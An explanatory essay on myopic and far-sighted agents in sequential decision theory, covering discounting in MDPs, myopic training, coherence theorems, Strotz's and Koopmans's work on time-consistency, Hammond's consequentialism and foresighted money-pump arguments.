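# Myopic and non-myopic behaviour in planning agents, and what coherence theorems say about it

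## Sequential decisions and the meanings of "myopic"

Many decisions come in series, where an early choice changes which options remain later. A chess player makes one move after another, and a household decides every month how much to save. The theory of sequential decisions describes such series and the best way to choose in them. An agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Some agents consider only the result of the next step, while others give up something now for a result much later. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists call agents that fail to look ahead "myopic", or short-sighted, though they do not all mean the same failure. Coherence theorems link consistent choice to maximising some quantity. They are relevant to myopia because it is far from obvious whether an agent can be both perfectly consistent and short-sighted.

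### States, rewards and the value of waiting

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what comes next, and it takes an action a. The state and action determine the next state s′, or at least its probabilities. They also determine a reward r(s, a), a number that measures how good that step was. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, a = π(s); in a task with a deadline, the action may also depend on the time. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …).

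In a small example, an agent in state s₀ can either take a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait. Waiting gives no reward and leads to s₁, then s₂, then s₃, where the agent collects 10 and the run ends. The policy of taking the first reward produces the trajectory (s₀, take), and the policy of waiting produces (s₀, wait, s₁, wait, s₂, wait, s₃, collect).

To compare the two, the agent needs a single total for each. The usual total, called the return, multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

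G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for discounting, which is that with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the return stays finite even in a task that never ends. In a task that does end, γ may equal 1. In the small problem, the reward of 1 arrives immediately and counts in full, while the reward of 10 arrives three steps later and is discounted to 10γ³. The agent therefore waits when 10γ³ exceeds 1, or when γ exceeds the cube root of 0.1, about 0.464.

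The same answer comes out step by step from the value function V, which gives the best total that the agent can still obtain from each state. Values obey the Bellman condition:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

A state's value is the highest sum the agent can get of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, averaged over possible next states if the outcome is random. We calculate these values backwards from the end. State s₃ is worth 10, so s₂ is worth 10γ and s₁ is worth 10γ². At s₀, the agent compares 1 with 10γ³.

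| γ | V(s₃) | V(s₂) | V(s₁) | Worth of waiting at s₀ | Choice at s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | take 1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.64 | take 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | wait |

The threshold of 0.464 is partly a property of the task. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) uses a similar environment to distinguish short-sighted agents from far-sighted ones. At every state, the agent can take a small reward and return to the start, or it can keep choosing a second action for N steps and then receive a reward more than N times as large. Because the small reward is available repeatedly, an agent gives up more by waiting. Suppose the 1-or-10 problem also loops, so that the agent returns to s₀ after each payout. A patient agent now forgoes a 1 at each of four steps, so waiting is better only when 10γ³ exceeds 1 + γ + γ² +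 γ³, which happens when γ exceeds about 0.602. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore waits in the one-off problem but takes the 1 every time in the looping one. To infer a discount factor from an agent's behaviour, we need to know what other rewards it could have had.

Some objectives have no discount factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the average-reward MDP among its variants, in which only the long-run average reward per step counts. In the looping problem, waiting earns 10 every four steps, an average of 2.5 per step, while taking earns an average of 1. The agent therefore waits, and would still wait if the delay grew to eight steps.

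### Four uses of one word

In its simplest sense, "myopic" means counting only near rewards. In the strictest case, the discount factor γ is 0, so the agent counts only the immediate reward and would take a reward of 1 now over a million later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted AI systems would be safer, calls such agents "time-limited myopic".

*Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how to infer people's goals from imperfect behaviour, compares two models of short-sightedness that weaken the strict case. One lowers γ. The other runs the Bellman calculation for only h steps, so it counts all rewards within h steps equally and ignores later ones. The models coincide at γ = 0 and h = 1, where only the immediate reward counts, but differ as γ and h increase. With h = 3 the agent takes the 1, because the 10 is the fourth reward; with h = 4 it waits. Suppose the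 later reward is instead 2,000 and ten steps away. An agent with γ = 0.5 values it at nearly 2 and waits, as an agent with any γ above 0 would for a large enough reward. An agent with h = 4 ignores rewards that far away, whatever their size.

Some authors, mostly in economics and philosophy, use "myopic choice" to describe an agent that plans far ahead but mispredicts its own later choices. For example, an agent might count immediate rewards in full and delayed rewards at 8 per cent of their value, however long the delay. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it may take 1 or begin the three-step wait for 10. On Monday both rewards are delayed, so they count for 0.08 and 0.8, and the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday the 1 is immediate and counts in full, while the 10 still counts for 0.8, so the agent takes the 1. A naive chooser doesn't foresee this reversal, whereas a sophisticated chooser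 does and picks the best plan that it will carry out.

On Monday the agent considered everything that was going to happen, so it is not short-sighted in the γ = 0 sense. A constant γ could not produce the reversal either, because the discounted values of the 1 and the 10 would have the ratio 1 to 10γ³ on whichever day the agent compared them. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, states the missing property as an axiom he calls dynamic consistency. It requires an agent to rank the plans that could follow an action in the same order before and after taking that action. The agent in this example violates the axiom because its ranking changes between Monday and Tuesday, although nothing happens except that a day passes.

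"Myopic" can also describe how a system was trained, regardless of how it now behaves. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy to obtain more reward, and ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow later in the run. Training is myopic when it credits an action only with the reward from the current step. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training seeks the policy that maximises r(s, π(s)) plus expected later reward, while myopic training maximises r(s, π(s)) alone. The paper equates the myopic objective with setting γ = 0 or using a horizon of one step.

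The resulting agent need not behave as if it had γ = 0. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which can learn by predicting one word-fragment at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. The reward may also reflect the trainer's foresight. If a trainer who knows about the later reward of 10 gives an immediate reward of 2 for waiting, an agent that learns only from immediate reward will learn to wait. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which is short-sightedness in what the trained system computes, and holds that the first does not guarantee the second. It also acknowledges that nobody has a precise account of myopic cognition, which is one reason the debate about such training has been hard to settle.

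In a broader sense, "myopic" describes what an agent's goals are about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an essay built around a small result on agents that value only a final state, calls a utility function "very myopic" if it mostly concerns details of the world close to the system itself, in time or in space. (A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers.) The discount factor γ does not capture distance in space. For example, a controller that keeps its own casing at 20 degrees and gives full weight to every moment of the next century has a γ of 1. It will wait three steps for a 10 if the 10 consists of better insulation for the casing. If the 10 consists of a forest on another continent, it will take the 1 whatever its γ, because its reward function has no term for forests.

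### How far a goal reaches and how far a search reaches

Myopia in each of these senses is distinct from a limit on computation. A goal's horizon is the stretch of future the agent cares about, while search depth is the number of steps the agent works through before it acts. A chess program can have a long horizon and a very shallow search if it scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score. It looks only one move ahead, but its goal is to win the game, perhaps sixty moves later. It will play well if the scores are good, because each score summarizes information about the rest of the game that a deeper search would otherwise have to find, and with perfect scores, one move of search is enough for perfect play.

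The 1-or-10 agent can work in the same way. If its γ is 0.5 and it already stores the value 2.5 for s₁, it only has to compare 1 with 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 at s₀. It then waits, without calculating what happens at s₂ or s₃. Conversely, an agent with γ = 0 may trace all four steps, foresee the 10, and still take the 1, because it gives future rewards no weight.

The two limits can produce the same behaviour. *Human irrationality* uses the h-step calculation to model what a person cares about, but the same calculation describes someone who cares about the whole future and runs out of time to think. Both take the 1 when h is 3. Given more time to calculate, or a reliable estimate of what s₁ is worth, the person who ran out of time switches to waiting, while the person who does not care about the fourth step still takes the 1. Observing that an agent ignores distant consequences is therefore weak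 evidence about its goals until someone has varied the computation available to it.

### What a coherence theorem links

A coherence theorem shows that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, such as never preferring A to B and also B to A, then those choices maximise some function, called the representation. The function's domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to, such as sums of money, states of the world at some date, or whole histories.

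The best-known case is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. In the version that Pitis uses, the preferences satisfy four axioms (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity) if and only if there is a function U such that the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

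Σ p(z)U(z) > Σ q(z)U(z)

where z runs over the outcomes. The numbers are unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. Nothing in the theorem dictates what the outcomes are. Pitis lets each z be a pair of a starting state and a policy to follow from there; an economist might let it be an amount of income.

The theorem also does not state that an agent is harmed if its preferences break an axiom. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the literature is commonly misread on this point. According to the post, none of the results usually called coherence theorems states that an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are clearly worse than some available alternative. This is true of the expected utility theorem, which is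 an equivalence and contains no penalty. Arguments about penalties need additional premises. One example is the money pump, in which an agent accepts a series of trades and ends up worse off by its own standards.

The Bellman condition can also serve as a consistency requirement. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay on stored values in programs and planners, calls a set of such values coherent when small parts of it satisfy the relations they should, and adds that this becomes interesting when the local relations together guarantee some large-scale property. In the 1-or-10 problem with γ at 0.5, suppose the entry for s₂ is 7. Comparing it with the neighbouring state s₃, worth 10, shows that the entry is wrong, because it should be half of 10, or 5. If every entry passes this kind of check, an agent that always moves to the best-scoring option gets the best total over the whole run.

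How much such a theorem rules out depends on what the utility function is defined over. If it is defined over whole trajectories, the theorem rules out nothing, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to what the agent does and 0 to everything else. Rewards for single steps are nearly as permissive, as *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes, because each action the policy takes can be given a reward large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. An observer could explain why the agent takes the reward of 1 by a γ of 0, a γ of 0.4, or a preference for taking things that is worth an extra 100 points. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* notes that short-term utility maximisation fits even the behaviour of a rock. The theorem constrains behaviour substantially when utility depends only on something narrow and distant, for instance when only the state at the last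 time step has value and earlier choices matter only through their effect on it.

An agent with γ = 0 disregards everything beyond the next step. Every entry in its row of the table still satisfies the Bellman condition, its choices maximise a well-defined quantity, and it never reverses a plan. It is consistent by these standards, so consistency about discounted reward does not require foresight. It remains open whether any defensible form of consistency requires an agent to care about the far future, or whether coherence theorems constrain long-range planning only in agents already assumed to care about it.

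## Consistent plans in economics and philosophy, 1955 to 1990

Economists encountered this question in the theory of saving. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of something to consume and plans to use it in the way that looks best today. He asked whether she would follow the plan if she were free to reconsider it later and everything turned out as she expected. He concluded that she generally would not. Whether she does depends on the shape of her discount function, and hardly at all on how heavily she discounts.

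### Why a planner revises the plan

On date τ (tau), Strotz's planner chooses the consumption path C(t) that maximises

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

This is the continuous counterpart of a discounted sum of rewards. The function u gives the satisfaction from consuming at date t, λ (lambda) is the weight on that satisfaction, and total consumption between 0 and T must equal the stock. Time enters through both u and λ, which Strotz illustrates with a glass of champagne on 26 September. He may value it because that day is his birthday, which belongs in u and stays the same as the date approaches. He may also value it more as the date gets closer, which belongs in λ because λ depends only on the delay t − τ.

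In the best plan, the weight on a date times the satisfaction from one more unit on that date is the same for every date. Otherwise the planner could gain by moving a little consumption from one date to another. Suppose a traveller has 110 litres of water for days 0, 1 and 2, her satisfaction from one more litre is inversely proportional to what she drinks that day, and her weights are 1/(1 + delay in days). On day 0 the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so her best plan is to drink 60, 30 and 20 litres. On day 1 she has 50 litres left, but the weights for the remaining days are now 1 and 1/2, so her best plan is 33.3 and 16.7 litres. She takes 3.3 litres from the last day, although she has had no news and likes water as much as before, because day 1 now counts twice as much as day 2, whereas on day 0 it counted one and a half times as much.

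If her weights had halved with each day of delay (1, 1/2, 1/4), day 1 would have counted twice as much as day 2 from either date. She would have planned 62.9, 31.4 and 15.7 litres and kept to the plan. Strotz proves that no other pattern of weights works in general. For a plan to survive reconsideration at every later date, λ must fall by the same proportion per unit of time at every delay, which leaves only

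λ(t) = kᵗ

with k a constant. He calls this the harmony case, and k is the discount factor γ under another name. The result extends to many goods at once, and to a u that depends on past consumption, provided that the present date affects the problem only by shifting λ.

### A reversal between two dated rewards

The traveller's weights follow a hyperbola, so economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. The effect is clearer when the agent chooses between a reward of 10 on day 10 and a reward of 15 on day 12.

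| Day of evaluation | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/13 = 1.15 | 15 |
| 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 | neither |
| 8 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 15/5 = 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 15/3 = 5 | 10 |

For a week the agent intends to hold out for the 15. From day 8 it wants the 10.

With a constant discount factor, the values on day d are 10γ¹⁰⁻ᵈ and 15γ¹²⁻ᵈ. Dividing both by γ¹⁰⁻ᵈ leaves 10 and 15γ², so the comparison does not depend on d. An agent with γ = 0.9 compares 10 with 12.15 and prefers the 15 on every day up to day 10. An agent with γ = 0.5 compares 10 with 3.75 and prefers the 10 on every day. So does an agent with γ = 0.001, for which the 15 is worth only 0.000015 even on day 10.

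An inconsistent agent can be more patient than a consistent one. Strotz concedes in a footnote that his inconsistent "spendthrift" may behave more conservatively than a consistent planner with a lower k. For example, suppose the choice is between 1 now and 10 after three steps. A hyperbolic agent values the 10 at 10/4 = 2.5 and waits, whereas a consistent agent with γ = 0.4 values it at 10 × 0.4³ = 0.64 and takes the 1.

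Strotz supposed that most people start life giving future satisfactions weights that drop steeply over short delays and then level off, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their discount rate were constant. His evidence was anecdotal. The United States Army gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, and sellers of used cars asked for no payment for two months. He also attributed heavy spending after pay-day in poor households to a failure to plan consistently. He noted that the sociologists he cited blamed anxiety over low and irregular incomes, and his observations do not distinguish between the two explanations.

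### What Koopmans's axioms fix and what they leave open

Strotz took the weighted total for granted and asked what the weights must be like. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started instead from a utility function over whole consumption programmes for an infinite future, (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), and asked what simple postulates about it imply. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page on the history of economic thought, sets out five:

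- Continuity: a small enough change to a programme makes only a small difference to its utility.
- Sensitivity: some change in the first period alone makes a programme better or worse.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of two first periods does not depend on what follows, if the same thing follows both, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on the first period they share.
- Stationarity: for programmes that begin with the same item c, (c, x) is at least as good as (c, y) if and only if x is at least as good as y.
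- Boundedness: there is a best programme and a worst one.

Stationarity has attracted most of the debate. It requires that if two plans share the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else forward doesn't change which plan is preferred. In the HET Website's example, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. The hyperbolic agent's preferences on day 0 already violate this. It prefers 15 on day 12 to 10 on day 10, but it also prefers 10 today to 15 in two days, which it values at only 5.

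Stationarity is therefore a condition on preferences at a single date, while a reversal involves preferences at two. The two are linked by the assumption that the agent applies the same weights to the same delays whenever it chooses. Suppose instead that an agent gives calendar days fixed weights, 1/11 for day 10 and 1/13 for day 12. On day 10 it still values the 10 at 0.91 and the 15 at 1.15, so it waits for the 15. It violates stationarity but never reverses its preference. Pitis, whose axioms for reward include dynamic consistency, compares that axiom to stationarity without equating the two.

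To see how stationarity produces a constant factor, suppose first that a programme's value is a sum, w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + w₃u(x₃) + … The HET Website's derivation adds this separability as a further assumption. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, obtain it from a condition on trade-offs: whether the pair (a, b) in the first two periods is better than the pair (c, d) must not depend on what comes afterwards, as long as the same thing follows both. Now put one common item in front of two programmes. Every later item moves back one place, so the weights w₂, w₃, w₄, … now do the work that w₁, w₂, w₃, … did before. If the ranking is never to change, the two lists must be proportional, and so

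w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂ = w₄/w₃ = … = ρ

The value of a programme is then u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, with the same ρ (rho) throughout.

ρ is less than 1, which is what Koopmans means by impatience, for a different reason. The programmes never end, so if ρ were equal to 1, a permanent improvement of any size would outweigh any sacrifice in the first period. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with a condition they call tail robustness. If a programme is better than receiving some constant amount for ever, it must remain better when that amount replaces everything after a sufficiently late date. They needed the condition partly because Koopmans's analysis had technical faults. He never stated which programmes the preferences covered, and his axioms implied bounded utility, which he had not intended. The issue does not arise in a problem with a last day, where an agent with a constant factor of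 1 is as consistent as any other.

In Bleichrodt and colleagues' theorem, each set of preferences that meets the conditions has exactly one ρ, but the conditions allow any value strictly between 0 and 1. An agent with ρ = 0.001 prefers 1 today to 999 tomorrow, and today it also prefers 1 on day 100 to 999 on day 101. It satisfies every condition and never revises a plan, so an extremely impatient agent can still be consistent over time.

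A discount factor of exactly 0 narrowly violates stationarity, because the agent is indifferent between any two programmes that share a first period. On day 0 it doesn't care whether it will get the 10 or the 15, but on day 10 it does. This change breaks a tie without reversing a preference, and any factor above 0 removes the problem. Strotz saw that consistency does not determine the discount rate. He asked which rate people should learn, if they ought to learn to discount at a constant rate. He thought this ethical question was perhaps unanswerable, because the person who chooses today and the person who lives with the choice later are in effect different people.

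Stationarity also often fails to describe behaviour, so economists have built alternatives to it. Bleichrodt and colleagues trace one alternative, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968. It reduces the value of every delayed reward by a constant factor for each period of delay, and by one extra factor that is the same for all delays. The agent who counted every delayed reward at 8 per cent discounted in this way.

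### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The outcome for an agent whose preferences reverse depends on how it treats its own future choices. Strotz described the spendthrift, or naive chooser, and the consistent planner, or sophisticated chooser. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third type, the resolute chooser, which adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it has adopted it.

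If the only decision comes on day 10, foresight doesn't change the payoff. Both choosers get 10, although the naive chooser expects 15 and the sophisticated chooser expects 10. Foresight helps if the agent can act on it before day 10. Suppose that on day 0 the agent can sign a binding contract that pays 12 on day 12 and removes the choice on day 10. The contract is worth 12/13, or 0.92, on day 0.

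| Chooser | Only the day-10 choice | Contract also available | Day-0 value with contract available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | gets 10 | declines it, gets 10 | 0.91 |
| Sophisticated | gets 10 | signs it, gets 12 | 0.92 |
| Resolute | gets 15 | declines it, gets 15 | 1.15 |

The sophisticated chooser gives up 3 of the 15 to protect itself from its later preferences, and it would sign for anything above 11.82. Strotz called this precommitment and gave everyday examples. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and he took his own nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments although he could have used the interest. He thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were certain, but since it isn't, they will also pay to keep their options open.

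When no contract is available, the sophisticated chooser must predict what it will do later and adapt to it. Strotz's solution in continuous time was for it to discount everything at a constant rate, the rate at which its true weights begin to fall. For the weights 1/(1 + delay), that is a factor of about 0.37 a day, which would make the agent far more impatient about distant dates than its true weights imply. The derivation is open to doubt because it holds fixed how much the agent consumes in each short interval, and so ignores the decision of how much to leave for later. If we instead work backwards through the traveller's three days, a sophisticated traveller drinks 60, 33.3 and 16.7 litres, as the naive one does. Strotz acknowledged that his theory did not cover the version in which a person decides only the current period's consumption, and that his work on that version was unfinished.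 Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, also found that Strotz's model of consistent planning may not be well defined when there are infinitely many options.

The economist Peter Hammond presented a general theory of naive and sophisticated choice in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). According to the abstract in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, a University of Warwick list of his papers, both kinds of chooser are likely to be "incoherent", meaning that no preference relation fits their choices. Under special assumptions, the two are coherent if and only if they coincide, which happens when the agent's tastes are "essentially consistent". In the contract example, when only two options are available, both choosers take the contract over the 10 and the 15 over the contract, but end up with the 10 when choosing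 between the 10 and the 15 on day 10. These choices form a cycle, 12 over 10, 10 over 15 and 15 over 12, of the kind used in money-pump arguments. With all three options available, the naive chooser gets the 10 and the sophisticated one gets the 12, so they don't coincide.

The resolute chooser escapes the circle because it always follows the day-0 ranking of 15, then 12, then 10. McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds, since the agent gets what the sophisticated chooser wants without paying to bind itself. In the example, the agent values the resolute result above the contract on both dates, by 1.15 to 0.92 on day 0 and by 5 to 4 on day 10. But on day 10 an agent that has signed nothing can also take 10 at once, which it then values at twice the resolute result. Strotz had already rejected loyalty to an old plan for the same reason, holding that it is irrational to follow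 a plan merely because it was once the best if it no longer is. McClennen has to maintain that having made the plan is itself a reason to follow it, but on day 10 only an agent that already gives weight to its plans will accept that reason.

### Consequences still open and risks already run

Reversals can also arise from risk, without any delay. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, analysed them with decision trees, diagrams that branch at each choice or chance event and end every path with a consequence. He opened with the hypothesis that "acts are valued by their consequences", which he thought almost nobody in decision theory questioned. Levi (2012) quotes this passage at the start of his discussion in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*.

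Hammond turns the hypothesis into two requirements. First, an agent should behave in the remaining part of a tree just as it would if that part were the whole tree. Second, the consequences it selects should depend only on which consequences are available, not on how the decisions are arranged in the tree. The hyperbolic agent fails the second requirement because it selects the 15 if it must decide on day 0 and the 10 if it may decide on day 10. Hammond proves that an agent meeting both requirements in every tree has a preference ordering that satisfies the independence axiom, meaning that if it prefers lottery p to lottery q, it also prefers a mixture of p with any third lottery to a mixture of q with that lottery in the same proportions. If its behaviour is also continuous, it maximises expected utility.

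Many people violate independence in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In tree form, there is an 11 per cent chance of reaching a choice between a certain 1 million and a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. In one version, the other 89 per cent also pays 1 million. Many people planning in advance would choose the certain 1 million, because that plan guarantees them 1 million. In another version, the other 89 per cent pays nothing, so the plans offer either an 11 per cent chance of 1 million or a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Many of the same people would then plan to gamble.

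Once they reach the choice, they face the same prospects in both versions. If they look only ahead, they must choose the same way in both, and so abandon one of their plans. An expected utility maximiser can follow its plan in both versions, because the 89 per cent branch contributes the same amount to both options and cancels, much as γ¹⁰⁻ᵈ cancelled in the comparison of dated rewards.

None of this requires the agent to be patient. Hammond's consequences can be dated payments, and a utility function that ranks 1 today above 999 tomorrow meets his requirements if the agent keeps the same ranking at every point in the tree. "Consequentialist" here means that the agent ignores paths that are no longer open, whether it cares about near or distant consequences.

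Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, agreed that a rational agent should carry out its plans but denied that it must ignore the closed paths. If an agent's preferences violate independence, the value it places on one branch depends on what the other branches contain. Machina argued that such an agent should continue to take into account a risk it has already run. When it reaches the choice in the second version of Allais's problem, it still compares the two complete prospects, including the 89 per cent chance of nothing that it has survived, and so it gambles as planned. In the first version it takes the certain million as planned. Hammond's requirement presupposes that branches can be valued separately, so Machina thought it could not serve as an independent argument against agents that don't value them that way.

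Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss, and the son asks for another. If the mother considers only the options still open, she again prefers tossing to handing the treat over, and she will go on tossing for ever. In fact she gives it to the daughter, because the son has had his chance.

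The positions differ on how the past may affect a choice. For Hammond, earlier events matter only if they have changed the consequences still available. Strotz lets past consumption shape present tastes but does not treat a past plan as a reason to act. Machina also counts outcomes that could have happened but didn't, so his agent already prefers to follow the plan when it comes to choose, and needs no resolve. The hyperbolic agent would also keep to its plan if it carried its day-0 weights forward to day 10, because it would still prefer the 15. McClennen's resolute chooser, by contrast, may want the 10 on day 10 but refuse it because of its earlier plan.

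A defender of Hammond can answer the example of the mother by describing the consequences more fully. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat without one" are then different outcomes, and the mother can stop after one toss while looking only ahead. But it is unclear how much the description should include. If every forgone risk becomes part of the outcome, Allais's two versions no longer present the same choice, and the requirement rules out almost no behaviour. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related objection to arguments from sequential choice, holding that an agent's behaviour in the decision trees they use does not show it to be irrational if its attitude to risky prospects is part of what it ultimately wants.

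Hammond's theorem also depends on how the agent would behave in every finite tree, including trees it will never meet. He had to exclude branches with probability zero, because nothing the agent does at a point it has no chance of reaching alters the probabilities of the consequences, so the requirements would permit any choice there. They would then permit any choice when the same decision stands alone, and the agent would have to be indifferent between all outcomes. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond conceded that his earlier work had not treated such events satisfactorily and allowed infinitely small probabilities in place of zero. The agent then maximises lexicographic expected utility, in which differences on the infinitely improbable branches decide only between options that tie on all the others.

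## Money pumps against agents that look ahead, 1955 to 2023

Hammond's requirements apply to every finite decision tree, but a money-pump argument needs only one, a series of offers in which an agent with a suspect pattern of preferences pays for something it could have kept for free. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a dean and a job candidate. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because the prestige is worth more to him than $500. For the same reason, he prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But he prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more and that is too much to give up. He starts with contract A. The dean charges him $20 to exchange A for C, $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange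 B for A. The candidate ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same exchanges.

Cyclic preferences can arise in ordinary ways. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), considers a person who compares options on several criteria and prefers whichever wins on most of them. With a hundred options and a hundred criteria, each option can beat the one before it on ninety-nine criteria, while the first also beats the last on ninety-nine.

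### The classic pump and an agent that sees it coming

Call the fee f, and suppose it is too small to reverse any of the preferences. The candidate cares which contract he ends up with, but he judges each exchange as if it were the only one he would ever make. Gustafsson calls this "myopic choice", which is another use of the word. The candidate goes from A to C − f, then to B − 2f, then to A − 3f. A naive chooser may do no better. It can make the first two trades planning to stop at B − 2f, but when the third offer arrives it plans again, prefers A − 3f to B − 2f, and accepts.

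An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work backwards, as a sophisticated chooser does. If a refusal ends the series, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. At the third offer the agent would hold B − 2f. It prefers A − 3f, so it would accept.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A − 3f, while refusing it leaves C − f. The agent prefers C − f, so it would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C − f, which the agent prefers to A. It accepts.

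The agent makes one trade and stops, so it pays a single fee and keeps C − f, which it prefers to what it had. Rabinowicz shows that the result holds for longer cycles and for any number of rounds. An agent that reasons this way accepts the first trade only if it prefers the outcome it correctly predicts, so it never finishes with something worse than it started with.

For some years many philosophers thought this settled the question. The candidate loses money because the dean knows which offers are coming and he doesn't, and anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent. To show that the preferences themselves are at fault, a money-pump argument has to work against an agent that knows the whole series of offers.

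### Pumps that work despite foresight

In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found that foresight had saved the agent only because a refusal ended the series of offers. In his version there are still three occasions for a trade, but a persistent exploiter repeats any refused offer on the next occasion. The agent's final holding then depends only on how many trades it makes: A after none, C − f after one, B − 2f after two and A − 3f after three. The agent prefers each outcome after the first to the one before it.

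The agent will therefore trade on the last occasion, whatever it holds. It will also trade on the second, because refusing would only reduce the total number of trades by one. On the first occasion it expects three trades if it accepts and two if it refuses. It prefers A − 3f to B − 2f, so it accepts and knowingly pays all three fees. If it could choose directly among the four outcomes, it would never pick A − 3f, because A would also be available. But to keep A it must refuse three times in a row, and it correctly predicts that it won't. Rabinowicz proves by induction that the agent keeps trading however long the series is.

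This reasoning has a weakness: the agent must assume that it would choose rationally even after it had already made an irrational move. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) tries to avoid that assumption. In an example Gustafsson uses to show its importance, the agent believes that if it accepted the first offer, it would foolishly refuse the other two and be left with C − f. If it refuses the first offer, it expects to trade twice and get B − 2f, which it prefers, so it refuses. Given this belief, the foolish refusals would happen only after an irrational move, and it is hard to see why a rational agent must trust itself at that point.

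In their replacement, the "upfront" pump, each offer ends the series if the agent accepts it:

1. Pay f and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B at no charge.
3. Exchange A for C at no charge.

An agent that refuses all three offers keeps A without paying. But at the third offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, so it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, so it pays at the first offer, because it prefers A − f to B.

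This version needs trust only at points that the agent can reach without choosing irrationally. If the agent could reach the third offer that way, it would take C there, which would make it irrational to have refused B at the second. So it can't reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. If it could reach the second offer that way, it would take B there, which would make it irrational to have refused the first. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational. If small sums of money never change the agent's ranking of A, B and C, the exploiter can chain many such rounds and charge more than $1,000,000 at the start.

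| Pump | Agent that ignores later offers | Agent that works backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classic, refusal ends the series | A − 3f | C − f |
| Persistent exploiter | A − 3f | A − 3f |
| Upfront | C | A − f |

Surprisingly, only an agent that looks ahead loses money in the pump in the last row. An agent that ignores later offers refuses to pay for A, which it already has, then refuses B, which it likes less than A, and then takes C for free.

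Gustafsson lists the argument's assumptions. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could keep for free. The second is that for every preference there is a loss too small to reverse it, so the exploiter can always charge some fee. The third, which is close to Hammond's first requirement, is that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. The fourth is that the series of offers is possible. The fifth is that preferences that force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter how rarely agents meet someone like the dean.

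An agent might object that it is entitled to avoid "A at a price, when I could have had it for nothing" because this is a worse outcome than "A at a price". As in the dispute over Hammond's trees, letting agents redescribe outcomes without limit would make any choice permissible, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that the agent should be indifferent here because it can already predict that it won't keep A, and so has effectively lost the chance to. He acknowledges that this is a substantive claim about what an agent may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not include. A resolute chooser can also avoid the money pump by deciding to keep A and refusing every offer, but it then has to turn down C at the third offer even though it prefers C.

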